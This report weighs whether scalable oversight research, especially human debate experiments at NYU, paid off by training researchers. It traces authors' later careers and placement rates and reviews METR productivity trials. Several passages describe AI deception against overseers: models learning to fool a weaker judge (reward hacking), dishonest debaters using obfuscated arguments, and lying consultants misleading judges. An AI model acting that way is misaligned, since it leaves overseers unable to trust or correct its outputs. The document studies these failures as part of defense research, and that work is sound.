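# Trained researchers as a return on scalable oversight research

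## What does it mean to say that oversight projects paid off in people?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways for people to supervise AI systems reliably on tasks they cannot fully judge themselves. People need such methods because developers train these systems on ratings. A person, or a model standing in for a person, rates the system's output, and training pushes the system towards whatever earned a high rating. If the rater cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, training rewards answers for sounding true. Researchers have worked on remedies for most of a decade, but much of that work has never become part of how AI companies build their models.

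One defence of scalable oversight research is that the projects trained researchers who later joined safety teams at AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators. On this view, what those researchers did there justifies the projects even if nobody ever uses the methods.

### A debate about a story the judge cannot read

The best-known method is debate, in which two AI systems, or people standing in for them, argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. Language models could not yet argue well enough, so Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, suggested in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that people debate in their place. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ran debates between people at New York University for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

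The judge gets a question about a science fiction story of roughly 28,000 characters, with two possible answers, and never sees the story. Two debaters have the full text, and each defends a randomly assigned answer, one correct and the other incorrect. The judge first writes down a probability for each answer, nearly always close to 50% because the story is unfamiliar. Both debaters then write an opening statement without seeing the other's, and after that they take turns. Each speech can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software highlights so the judge knows it is verbatim. Anything else a debater writes may be a lie. After each round the judge revises the probabilities and either stops or accepts a small penalty to hear more.

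A judge scores log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. The best possible score is zero. A judge who continues twice and ends at 80% for the right answer scores about −0.42, compared with about −2.42 for ending at 80% for the wrong answer. Judges do best by reporting what they really believe, and the penalty for continuing discourages them from prolonging the debate until they have read most of the story. A debater's score is the logarithm of the final probability the judge gives to that debater's answer, so debaters gain only by persuading the judge.

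Rules of this kind make up an oversight protocol: who sees what, who argues or answers, who judges, and what earns a reward. (The phrase in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on the subject, is "rules of the game".)

The hope is that in a debate, an opponent who has read the same story will expose a liar. If one debater quotes a line out of context, the other can quote the next line. To test this, Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, where the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Lying consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 took the experts' role, debate's advantage disappeared, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The comparison is imperfect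 because the team added consultancy four months into data collection and the group of debaters changed along the way. The result is decent evidence that debate between skilled people helps judges on one kind of question.

### Why a method can wait for years

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), written eight years after debate was proposed, still describes its results as an update on whether debate is feasible. The Google DeepMind team trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the model from learning to fool the judge and raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points. In early runs, the critic won almost every round by being wordy, so the team had to limit critiques to 150 words. The earlier experiments they review had mixed results.

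There are also theoretical reasons for caution. In its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points to the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which honesty can be intractably harder than deception in some debate games because a liar can build an argument so tangled that even the honest debater cannot find the flaw. Debate may also fail when the judge is a weaker AI model rather than a human, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports. This is in tension with the Google DeepMind result, where the judge was a weaker AI model.

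Companies have also needed these methods less than their inventors expected. Much recent progress came from training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of advanced AI, said in December 2025 that the worry about models whose arguments people struggle to follow was "basically not true of current AI systems", according to the 80,000 Hours transcript. AI has advanced quickly in the year since then.

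Even a method that works has to wait to be adopted. Shah told the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, that a model such as Gemini must satisfy perhaps 100 constraints at once and that a change made for safety interferes with other constraints in ways nobody foresaw, so a company can make only a few safety changes at a time.

Which of these explanations is right matters to the talent defence. If debate is unused because it is too early to use it, its findings may still prove useful, and the trained people are an additional benefit. But if debate does not work, the case for the research rests mostly on the people it trained, along with whatever others learned from the failure.

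### The defence, premise by premise

A talent effect is the safety work that happens because a project trained, screened or attracted people, apart from the project's findings. Take an invented research assistant who spends a year running debates like those in New York. The assistant learns, among other things, that dishonest debaters often take longer to write, so that the platform must hold back both speeches until both are in, or the judge will read the delay as a clue. Later the assistant designs tests of AI systems at a government institute. For the debate project to earn credit for that later work, five things have to be true:

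1. The project taught the assistant something.
2. The assistant used it later.
3. Without the project, the assistant would not have had the skill, or would not have had the post.
4. Without the assistant, the post would not have gone to someone equally good.
5. The later work did good.

A CV gives weak evidence about the first two premises and none about premises 3 and 4, which concern what would have happened without the project. Someone keen enough to spend a year on debate in 2023 may well have found another way into the field. Premise 5 is less obvious than it looks, because people in AI safety disagree sharply about which safety work helps, and even an excellent evaluation does little good if it changes no decision. Each premise can also be only partly true, and the shortfalls compound.

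This report reconstructs the argument from partial statements, mostly about safety research in general. The closest statement comes from a 2025 exchange in the comments on an online essay, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In it, Gietelink Oldenziel argued that people will increasingly direct AI systems that do the research, and that people who understand the subject better will get more out of those systems. A commenter asked whether current safety research was therefore more about training researchers than about the knowledge it yields. Gietelink Oldenziel had not meant that, but called it a valid reading and added that "both functions seem significant". Another commenter took nearly the opposite view, that skill at supervising AI researchers will not be the bottleneck for long, so it is better to work on scalable oversight for its results.

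Anthropic made a version of this claim when it announced a fellowship for 10 to 15 people, with scalable oversight among the listed topics. The company said it had seen in earlier collaborations that supporting people in their first safety research speeds up progress, whatever their previous experience, and that it expected the programme to expand the pool of researchers. These statements bear on premises 1, 2 and 5, but they do not address where the fellows would otherwise have gone. As an employer, Anthropic also has an interest in a larger pool.

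Some defences of oversight research rest on its findings rather than on the people it trains. Irving and Askell expected their experiments to stay useful even if something better replaced debate, because the experiments would show how to gather reliable judgements from human beings: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* gives similar kinds of reasons for a $525,000 grant to Ought, a new non-profit studying how people and machine learning systems could share the work of deliberation, an approach closely related to debate. Open Philanthropy made the grant because the research seemed important and neglected, a trusted adviser was excited by it, and the founder seemed ready to change course if plans went wrong. There were also minor signs that the organisation was well run. Open Philanthropy planned to ask later about hiring, research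 progress and whether other researchers were building on the work. The document does not mention what the staff might go on to do elsewhere, so the talent defence was not part of the original case for this grant, though one grant proves little about the field.

### Four ways to produce a talent effect

The five premises fit a project that teaches its participants. A project can also add to the supply of safety researchers without teaching them much, but then a different claim replaces premise 1 and needs different evidence.

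To show that a project taught people a skill, researchers would need to measure the skill before and after the project, do the same for similar people who did not take part, and then find signs of the skill in later work. Research on forecasting comes close to this. Irving and Askell cite work in which brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one to two years later. Without a comparison, it is easy to credit a project with skills its members already had. In the New York study, 12 of the 19 people who debated and judged were undergraduates on the university's debate team; Julian Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the researchers hired half the team. All 12 had at least a year of competitive experience, so they could already argue before the study began.

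A project may instead reveal who is already good at the work. The two best judges in New York got all 36 of their debates right, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. Irving and Askell had hoped for something like this and wrote of finding "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who reliably beat professionals. The same can happen with researchers: an employer sees who runs a clean experiment and hires that person, who may have learned nothing new. To show that a project paid off this way, one would need evidence that performance on it predicted later performance better than references and an interview already did, and that an employer acted on the difference. Picking out the two best judges after the results are known overstates their ability, since some of their record is luck, and picking out a project's most successful former members has the same problem.

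Recruiting people from outside the field was an explicit aim from early on. Irving and Askell called for psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to work on AI safety. In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of their paper, they wrote that the company planned to hire social scientists full time. In an October 2025 keynote, published as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving estimated that a few thousand person-years had gone into alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), most of them into a handful of approaches, so a few ideas from other disciplines might make a large difference. The programme he was speaking for has since drawn more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and the 60 winners include mathematicians, economists and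 cognitive scientists. The applications show interest, but to establish a talent effect we would also need evidence that these people were not already on their way into the field, that they stayed after the grant ran out, and that the oversight questions attracted them rather than the funding.

Some people would have entered the field anyway, only later. The project deserves credit only for the time by which it sped up their entry. The useful evidence for estimating that time is what they planned before the project and when comparable people without such a project entered the field. If the invented assistant would have reached the government institute in 2026 but got there in 2024, the project produced two extra years of work. Those two years could still be worth a lot if early learning compounds, as Gietelink Oldenziel's argument implies. They are worth much less if human and AI research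 simply add up and AI systems will soon do most of it.

### What a dataset is worth without its makers

Michael and colleagues also released the code for their debate platform and a dataset of transcripts for training models. These are not returns on training people, even though the same people made them. If a contractor had produced identical files and then left AI research for good, the files would be just as useful, but there would be no talent effect. The same is true of the consultancy comparison, since any team can now test debate against it without having met the people who devised it.

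Know-how is harder to classify. The New York team went through their judges' mistakes and found that in a quarter of the debates that went wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round. They published this with a remedy, making judges wait at least one more round, so the lesson is available whether or not the team's members stay in the field. Whatever they learned from months of watching judges but did not write down left with them, and that part does belong to the talent effect.

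## Who worked on oversight projects, and where did they go?

The simplest argument for a talent effect is that Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Amanda Askell and William Saunders all worked on scalable oversight in its early years and went on to organisations that work on AI safety.

Barnes is probably the strongest example. At OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano had people debate simple but counterintuitive physics questions, mostly from the book *Thinking Physics*. According to Michael and colleagues, these debates revealed the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes later founded METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and was still its chief executive in February 2026. The debates may not have led directly to METR, though. METR's staff biography, *Beth Barnes*, also mentions forecasting work with DeepMind's chief scientist and, at OpenAI, checks of code-writing models for misalignment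 before their release. Those checks look more like METR's work than the physics debates do.

Saunders has worked in more parts of the field than anyone else here. After jobs at Google and Ought, the non-profit that Open Philanthropy funded in 2018, Saunders joined OpenAI's alignment team to work on scalable oversight and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), then moved to METR's technical staff. Saunders had left METR by June 2026, and METR's *William Saunders* lists no next employer, so whether this career counts as a success for oversight research depends on when it is judged.

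The other three helped to invent the methods. Irving and Christiano wrote the 2018 debate proposal with a third researcher, and Askell wrote the 2019 call for social scientists with Irving. Christiano also ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and led early research on training AI systems from human preferences. According to METR's biography *Paul Christiano*, Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. METR lists Christiano as a former adviser and may have stopped updating the biography, so it is weak evidence that Christiano still runs the non-profit. By October 2025 Irving was speaking for a UK AISI funding programme. The institute has also kept working on debate. Its post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explores ways to protect a debate protocol from consistent mistakes by human judges. Askell went to Anthropic and, with Samuel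 Bowman, co-wrote a 2022 study of how to measure progress on scalable oversight.

These three surely learned from their own projects, but it would be odd to say that debate research trained the people who came up with debate. Any evidence that it produced new researchers has to come from people who arrived later.

A worse problem with the list is that all five people on it could have gone into safety even if oversight research hardly ever led to a career there. Suppose 25 people had worked on early oversight projects and 20 of them went into safety. Someone asked for examples would name the best known of the 20. If 200 people had worked on those projects and the same 20 went into safety, the examples would be identical, but the share would be 10% instead of 80%. People who left the field don't speak at safety conferences or publish safety papers, so nobody thinks of them as examples.

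### Eleven authors

The remedy is to list people by a rule that ignores how their careers turned out, then follow everyone on the list. Three papers from New York University provide such a list. The debate study by Michael and colleagues has seven authors. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with Google, has eight. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes training AI models to debate by having them practise against copies of themselves. Eleven different people worked on these papers. David Rein and Julian Michael worked on all three, and six of the eleven worked on only one.

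Researchers change jobs often and their web pages are slow to reflect it, so each position below is accurate only as of the date given. "Safety team" here means a group at a company, a government institute or an independent evaluator that works on the safety of the most capable AI systems.

| Author | Papers | Latest known position | As of | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Bowman | Debate, GPQA | Anthropic, technical safety | September 2026 | Safety team |
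| Asa Cooper Stickland | GPQA | UK AISI, research scientist | April 2026 | Safety team |
| Julian Michael | All three | Meta, safety, evaluation and alignment | January 2026 | Safety team |
| David Rein | All three | Probably METR | November 2025 | Safety team |
| Samuel Arnesen | Self-play | OpenAI, alignment team | July 2025 | Safety team |
| Richard Yuanzhe Pang | GPQA | Meta, Llama research team | September 2024 | Other AI work |
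| Vishakh Padmakumar | Debate | Stanford, language technology | August 2026 | Academia |
| Betty Li Hou | GPQA | New York University, doctoral student | Summer 2026 | Academia |
| Jackson Petty | Debate, GPQA | New York University, doctoral student | January 2026 | Academia |
| Julien Dirani | Debate, GPQA | Carnegie Mellon, neuroscience postdoc | July 2025 | Academia |
| Salsabila Mahdi | Debate | Unknown | – | Unknown |

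Five of the eleven went to safety teams, which is a lot for a small university group. Four went to academia, one went to other AI work, and the remaining person's destination is unknown.

The rule removes the bias in picking people from within this group, but not the bias in picking the group itself. These are well-known papers from a lab whose senior author worked at Anthropic. An obscure oversight project at a university with no such connection might have a much worse record. Finding out would require listing oversight papers from many institutions and tracing all their authors in the same way.

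### The five who joined safety teams

Bowman does not count as a possible trainee, because he finished his doctorate in 2016 and was an associate professor before the project began. According to NYU, he went on research leave in summer 2022 and spent most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic, so he was already at an AI company when the debate team ran its first pilots that autumn. He also brought in the project's funding and led the university's Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024. Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* still lists him at Anthropic in September 2026. None of the nine other authors with a known destination joined him there, which is slight evidence against the idea that the group was simply a recruiting channel for Anthropic.

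That leaves four of ten, and the four are quite different cases.

Arnesen's career fits the talent defence most closely, since Arnesen came from outside safety research, joined an oversight project and left it for a safety team. Arnesen was a software engineer in Amazon's advertising division, then worked on scalable oversight as a research engineer at New York University, and by July 2025 was on OpenAI's alignment team. But Arnesen was already unusually well qualified for a project on training language models to debate, having written an undergraduate thesis at Princeton on training language models by reinforcement learning and been runner-up at the World Universities Debating Championship.

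Rein also changed direction. The dblp bibliography *David Rein*, last updated in November 2025, lists papers from 2020 and 2021 on detecting eye disease in scans and on classifying people who strategically withhold data about themselves. The second subject is fairly close to debate, where a judge depends on what interested parties choose to reveal. In 2023, while working on debate, Rein was also at Cohere, an AI company. Rein's three papers from 2025 are all with Barnes. They cover the length of tasks AI systems can complete, a collection of software tasks calibrated against human performance, and the effect of AI tools on experienced programmers' productivity. A bibliography shows co-authors, not employers, but three papers in a year with METR's founder make METR by far the most likely employer.

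Michael and colleagues thank Barnes, Irving and Christiano for comments on a draft of the debate paper, which may help explain how Rein later came to work with Barnes, though the two may be unrelated. If they are related, project members benefited partly from an introduction, which can matter as much as a skill when a small organisation is hiring. The acknowledgement also shows that three of the five people on the remembered list read this team's work before it came out, so the remembered names and the New York authors belong to the same small circle and aren't independent samples.

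Michael had just finished a doctorate when the debate project began and was a postdoctoral researcher under Bowman from 2022 to 2024, according to IQ.wiki's *Julian Michael*, an online encyclopedia entry and not a strong source. The doctoral work included ways of collecting careful linguistic judgements from crowds, which was close to what the debate study needed. After the postdoc, Michael headed the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, and by January 2026 was working on safety, evaluation and alignment at Meta. The same entry links the move to Meta, in mid-2025, to a larger transition involving Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. If that is right, the Meta job is poor evidence about debate research. The Scale AI job is better evidence, because Michael went straight from a postdoc to running a safety lab. Michael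 was only partly a trainee, since a new postdoc isn't senior but this one led much of the work and helped to train the others.

Stickland's case is the weakest of the four, because a few months on GPQA can't have been what brought Stickland into the field. According to The Org's *Asa Cooper Stickland*, a third-party directory entry, the New York postdoc began in August 2023, and GPQA appeared that November. By then Stickland was already doing safety research. Stickland's own *Asa Cooper Stickland* lists a period under Owain Evans in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. A 2023 paper from that collaboration examines whether language models know facts about themselves and their situation. By January 2026 Stickland was at the UK institute working on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are untrustworthy. AISI's *Asa Cooper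 Stickland* still listed the same employer in April 2026.

MATS and the New York group could each reasonably count Stickland among their former members who went into safety. If every programme counts this way, their totals will add up to more people than the field has gained.

### The six who did not

By September 2024, Pang was on Meta's Llama research team, working on post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a model behaves after its initial training on text. Pang gives "alignment" as an example of that work. In this setting, the word covers most efforts to make a model respond as its developers want, so the table puts Pang under other AI work. A more generous count could put him under safety, but that wouldn't strengthen the talent defence much, because he had been a visiting researcher at Meta since October 2022, more than a year before GPQA appeared. The evidence is also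 more than two years old, which is a long time at an AI company.

Two of the academics do not seem to have changed fields because of an oversight project. Dirani studies how the brain represents the meanings of words, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Julien Dirani* describes research with brain imaging. Apart from the two New York papers, the publications Dirani listed in May 2026 are about language, the brain and psychology. Padmakumar's doctoral interests were creative text generation and bias in language models, according to NYU Center for Data Science's *Vishakh Padmakumar*. In August 2026 Stanford SALT Lab named Padmakumar as an organiser of its talk series on socially aware language technology.

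Petty and Hou are still doctoral students. In January 2026 Petty was in the fourth year of a doctorate in linguistics, studying how language models learn language. Hou is studying AI ethics and safety in computer science, and spent summer 2026 as a fellow at Stanford's RegLab. Counting her under "academia" hides her safety research, though her interest in ethics predates GPQA, since she held a fellowship in applied ethics as an undergraduate. Stanford RegLab's page *Betty Hou* mentions GPQA's spotlight distinction at the Conference on Language Modeling, which suggests that a successful oversight paper has some value as a credential, apart from whatever its authors learned from writing it.

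The most important missing case is Mahdi, one of three joint first authors on the debate study, who did nearly as much of the work as Michael. Where Mahdi went next is unknown. This shouldn't count as a failure, since plenty of people in safety keep no public profile, but dropping Mahdi from the count would wrongly assume that the gap is random. People who leave research have less reason to keep up a professional page, so those who can't be traced are probably less likely to be in safety than those who can.

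### How much the count depends on the counting

A placement rate is the share of a project's former members who later work in AI safety. For these three papers, both who counts as a former member and whose later work counts as AI safety are debatable.

| Who is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| All eleven authors, safety teams only | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Leaving out Bowman | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Leaving out Bowman, and counting Hou's safety research at a university | 5 of 10 (50%) |
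| Leaving out Bowman, Mahdi and the two current doctoral students | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Leaving out Bowman, and adding the 13 other people who debated and judged, if none entered safety | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The last row is a deliberately pessimistic guess because the careers of those thirteen people, twelve student debaters and a master's student, are unknown. They spent months arguing and judging under an oversight protocol, and several attended sessions on what had gone wrong in earlier debates. If oversight projects bring new people into safety, the effect should be clearest in this group, since hardly any of them could have been heading there already. But an author list leaves them all out, so measuring a project's effect on people would require keeping in touch with its hired students as well as its authors.

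Leaving out Bowman and counting the other ten authors seems the fairest simple choice, but the resulting 40% is very rough. Even if these ten were a random sample of everyone who has worked on oversight, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. They also weren't a random sample, since they worked in one city, largely under one professor, when AI companies were hiring fast.

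Michael and colleagues list ten kinds of work on the debate project, besides setting its overall direction, and name the authors responsible for each. Michael worked on nine of them, Mahdi on eight and Rein on seven. These included designing the experiment, recruiting and managing the debaters, and running the feedback sessions. Petty worked on four. Dirani and Padmakumar worked on only one, debating and judging.

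Of the three people who did the most work, two went to safety teams and the third's destination is unknown. The three junior authors who did the least all stayed in academic fields outside safety. This pattern fits two explanations. Working on the project may have turned people into safety researchers, with more work having more effect, or those who already cared about safety may have taken on most of the work while colleagues busy with doctorates on other subjects helped. Data on these six people can't show which explanation is right. A count of a thousand authors would show much more precisely where people went, but it couldn't settle the question either, because it would leave out what they wanted before they joined and what they would have done otherwise.

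### Two people outside the list

The count leaves out Jacob Pfau because he isn't an author of any of the three papers. As of December 2025, according to MATS's *Jacob Pfau*, he was a research scientist at UK AISI and a doctoral student at New York University working on scalable oversight. Including him would improve the numbers and would not be false, since he comes from the same university and works on the same subject. But he comes to mind because he has a job at a safety institute, so adding him would bring back the bias that the fixed list was meant to remove. The fair way to include him would be to follow every doctoral student at the university who has worked on oversight, including those nobody has heard of since.

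Joe Collman worked on debate for a while, then joined the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. He also ran the technical side of the London extension of MATS. He counts as a success if we look only at where people went, since he now works on AI safety. But he doesn't expect research on debate, or on scalable oversight more generally, to do much to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, though he allows that he may be wrong.

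Collman's scepticism is awkward for anyone who defends the research by its findings, because he has done some of it. It matters less if the defence is the people the research trains, because they can be valuable even if the method doesn't work. But Collman supports that defence only if working on debate made him better at governance work or more likely to take it up, and his job title isn't evidence of either. He is also another example recalled from memory, and one sceptic doesn't show that people tend to leave oversight research unconvinced. In January 2026, Michael, who did more of the New York debate work than anyone else, was still especially interested in using debate to train and evaluate AI systems.

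## What skills did the projects teach, and were they used later?

If oversight projects taught people skills that they later used elsewhere in AI safety, David Rein's work is a good place to look for them. Rein helped to run the debate study in New York, was first author of GPQA, and then went to METR. (The bibliography only made that last step probable, but AXRP's *47*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, introduces Rein as a METR researcher in September 2025.)

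The skills the projects most likely taught are running experiments on people, designing evaluations, and designing the rules of an oversight method. A convincing case that a skill was used later would show the same person using it in an oversight project and again in later safety work. It would also need some sign that the first use led to the second, such as a citation or a remark in an interview, and would have to rule out more ordinary ways of learning the skill, such as a degree in psychology or statistics. Missing citations are only weak evidence against a link, because researchers cite findings but rarely cite where they learned a skill.

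### People in place of machines

The experimental method comes from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honest arguments win when both debaters argue as well as they can. They proposed experiments in which people play both debaters and the judge. Researchers in human-computer interaction had already used a similar method, in which a hidden person plays a machine that nobody has built yet, but in the debate experiments everyone knows that all the participants are human.

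The main difficulty is choosing what to debate. The experimenters must know the right answer to score the judge, but the judge must not be able to guess it. The debaters must know more than the judge, but neither debater should be able to prove the whole case within the length limit. The judge needs something to check, so a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be useless. A liar's manner, such as tone of voice or a long pause, should not give the lie away, because an AI system might not have the same habits. Ideally the task would also resemble real work, have plenty of questions and participants, and test for a known human bias. Irving and Askell doubted that a single experiment could meet all these conditions.

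They had already tried two debate setups. In the first, both debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. The debaters described the picture and drew rectangles on it, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel, the only part of the debate guaranteed to be true. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller patches until one pixel settled it. But a judge could ruin the game by asking each side to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is much easier when describing a real picture than when inventing one. A win of that kind might not carry over to AI debaters.

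The second pilot was a debate on theoretical computer science with a layperson as the judge. The judge misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding because the format gave the judge little chance to speak. Letting the judge ask questions fixed this in the next debate.

Irving and Askell wrote that a background in machine learning was not enough for these experiments, and that they could not specify all the backgrounds they needed because of their "lack of experience outside of ML". Their original proposal therefore assumed that social scientists already had the necessary skills and that oversight research would have to recruit them. Machine learning researchers may still have learned these skills by working on such projects.

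### What the New York team learned by doing it

The debate study by Michael and colleagues meets most of the 2019 conditions because the judge doesn't know the story and has verified quotations to check. Nobody judged two questions about the same story, since the judge would already know part of it by the second debate. Participants completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023, and GPT-4 argued in 163 of them.

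The team learned some of this from mistakes in its early pilots. In some of them, the judge could not speak during the debate, which ended only when both debaters agreed to stop. The debaters repeated the same points, unsure whether they had answered them, and often stopped too soon because the honest debater overestimated how clear the case was to someone who hadn't read the story. The team then let the judge ask questions. Irving and Askell had described much the same problem and solution four years earlier, in a paper that Michael and colleagues cite. The team may have wanted to check for itself, or reading about the problem may not have been enough. If reading wasn't enough, people do learn something from running these experiments that they don't learn from the published papers.

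The more serious lesson was about comparison groups. The team added consultancy too late to assign sessions to the two formats at random, and by then the judges had months of practice at debates and none at consultancies. That practice may have made them better judges in general, which would help consultancy, or better judges of debates in particular, which would exaggerate debate's advantage. Michael and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that different people had judged the two formats, with a statistical model that accounts for each judge's skill. Debate's advantage remained statistically significant, but only barely. If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time, or 4.9% after the adjustment. The adjustment doesn't account for the effects of practice. The team partly attributed the uneven data collection to limits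 on "researcher foresight".

### The same method with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR experiment, tested whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. Unlike the debate study, it used random assignment. Sixteen developers listed tasks they needed to do on large software projects they knew well, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks. Because they had defined each task in advance, they couldn't make AI look good by splitting one job into three or by writing more code than the job needed.

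The trial measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and estimated S at +19%, so a job that takes two hours without AI would take about two hours and 23 minutes with it. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Their forecasts were useful in another way. By bad luck the tasks where AI was allowed were slightly harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take, and the raw averages differ by 34%. Correcting for expected difficulty brings the difference down to 19%.

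Like the debate study, METR's study had participants write down their beliefs beforehand and later compared those beliefs with the truth. The mismatch was part of the finding in both studies. The New York judges were overconfident when they gave an answer more than a 90% chance of being right, and METR's developers were wrong about whether AI was helping them. Both teams also used scoring rules, which are formulas that reward people for accurate forecasts. METR used one to pay outside experts for predicting the result, and the experts in economics and machine learning were even further off than the developers.

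But the references link the two papers through statistics rather than through the work in New York. The only work that both papers cite is a 2007 article on scoring rules by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery in a statistics journal. None of the trial's 45 references is a study of debate, and GPQA appears only among the benchmarks on which AI models do well. Becker and colleagues set out to improve on other studies of programmers using AI, including one in which AI made people 56% faster at writing a very basic web server.

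The division of labour is a bigger problem for the talent defence. Joel Becker and Nate Rush designed, implemented and led the trial, and neither is an author of any of the three New York papers. According to the published record, the two people with a background in debate had other roles. Barnes, who had run debates between people at OpenAI, gave feedback and guidance, and Rein contributed to the writing and the framing of the results. Either may have shaped the design in unrecorded conversations, and Barnes, as METR's founder, presumably had some say in whether to run the trial. Someone with good training in experimental psychology, economics or statistics could have designed the trial, since random assignment and regression are standard material in all three.

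### What METR has found since

The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first one. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without it, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI helps most, which random assignment couldn't correct, and METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit.

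One remedy METR considered was to give everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script with help from one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight.

| METR study | What METR assigned at random | Result | Barnes or Rein among the contributors? |
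|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, July 2025 | Whether a task could use AI | 19% more time with AI | Both |
| Second trial, February 2026 | Whether a task could use AI | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones; neither clearly different from zero | Rein |
| Pilot, November 2026 | Which AI model a person used | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model | Neither |

Three studies are too few for a trend, but METR evidently has people who can run experiments like these without Barnes or Rein listed as contributors. METR also seems to teach its staff something. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier finding that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. If so, taking part in research, or just working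 beside it, taught them to think more carefully. In the talent defence, debate experiments have this effect, but here it would have come from METR's own trial.

### Questions that experts can answer and supervisors cannot

The connection between New York and METR is closer in evaluation design. To test an oversight method, researchers need questions that an expert can answer and a supervisor can't. A supervisor who already knows the answer doesn't need the method, and nobody can score the result unless an expert knows the answer.

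Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, an existing set of reading comprehension questions, and used earlier readers' results to pick the hard ones. They kept a question only if most of five readers who had 45 seconds to look at the story got it wrong and every reader with unlimited time got it right. They also dropped questions that a reader could settle with one or two sentences of context, since a single quotation would end the debate.

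GPQA (2023) applies the same idea to science. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions in their own subjects. A second specialist in the same subject tried each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and another specialist tried the new version. Then three skilled people from other fields tried it with unrestricted use of the web. In the main set of 448 questions, specialists who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject were right 65% of the time. The non-specialists were right 34% of the time, after spending more than half an hour per question on average. Random guessing would score 25%.

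An oversight method would have to close the gap between 34% and 65%. This gap differs from the one in the debate study, where the judge knew less only because the story was hidden. Seeing the right page of the textbook won't necessarily help a judge who can't follow quantum mechanics. UK AISI's researchers noted in 2025 that debate's positive results with hidden texts had not so far carried over to settings where the judge and the debaters have similar information, so questions like GPQA's test the harder and more realistic case.

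The properties that made GPQA useful for oversight also made it a convenient test for AI models. The answers are known, a program can mark them, and looking things up doesn't help much. Developers could put the questions directly to a model, without a human supervisor. Rein told AXRP that by September 2025 models could answer questions of this kind and the benchmark was mostly or nearly saturated, meaning that scores had little room left to rise. This progress has some benefit for oversight research, because researchers had been using human debaters to imitate a model that knows more than its judge.

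### From right answers to working hours

At METR, Rein was first author of a set of software tasks called HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks. The tasks supply much of the material for METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, with Rein and Barnes among the authors, timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. In a simple version of the calculation, the probability that a model completes a task which takes people time *t* is

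P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, P is one half. For OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models at the time, *h* was about 110 minutes.

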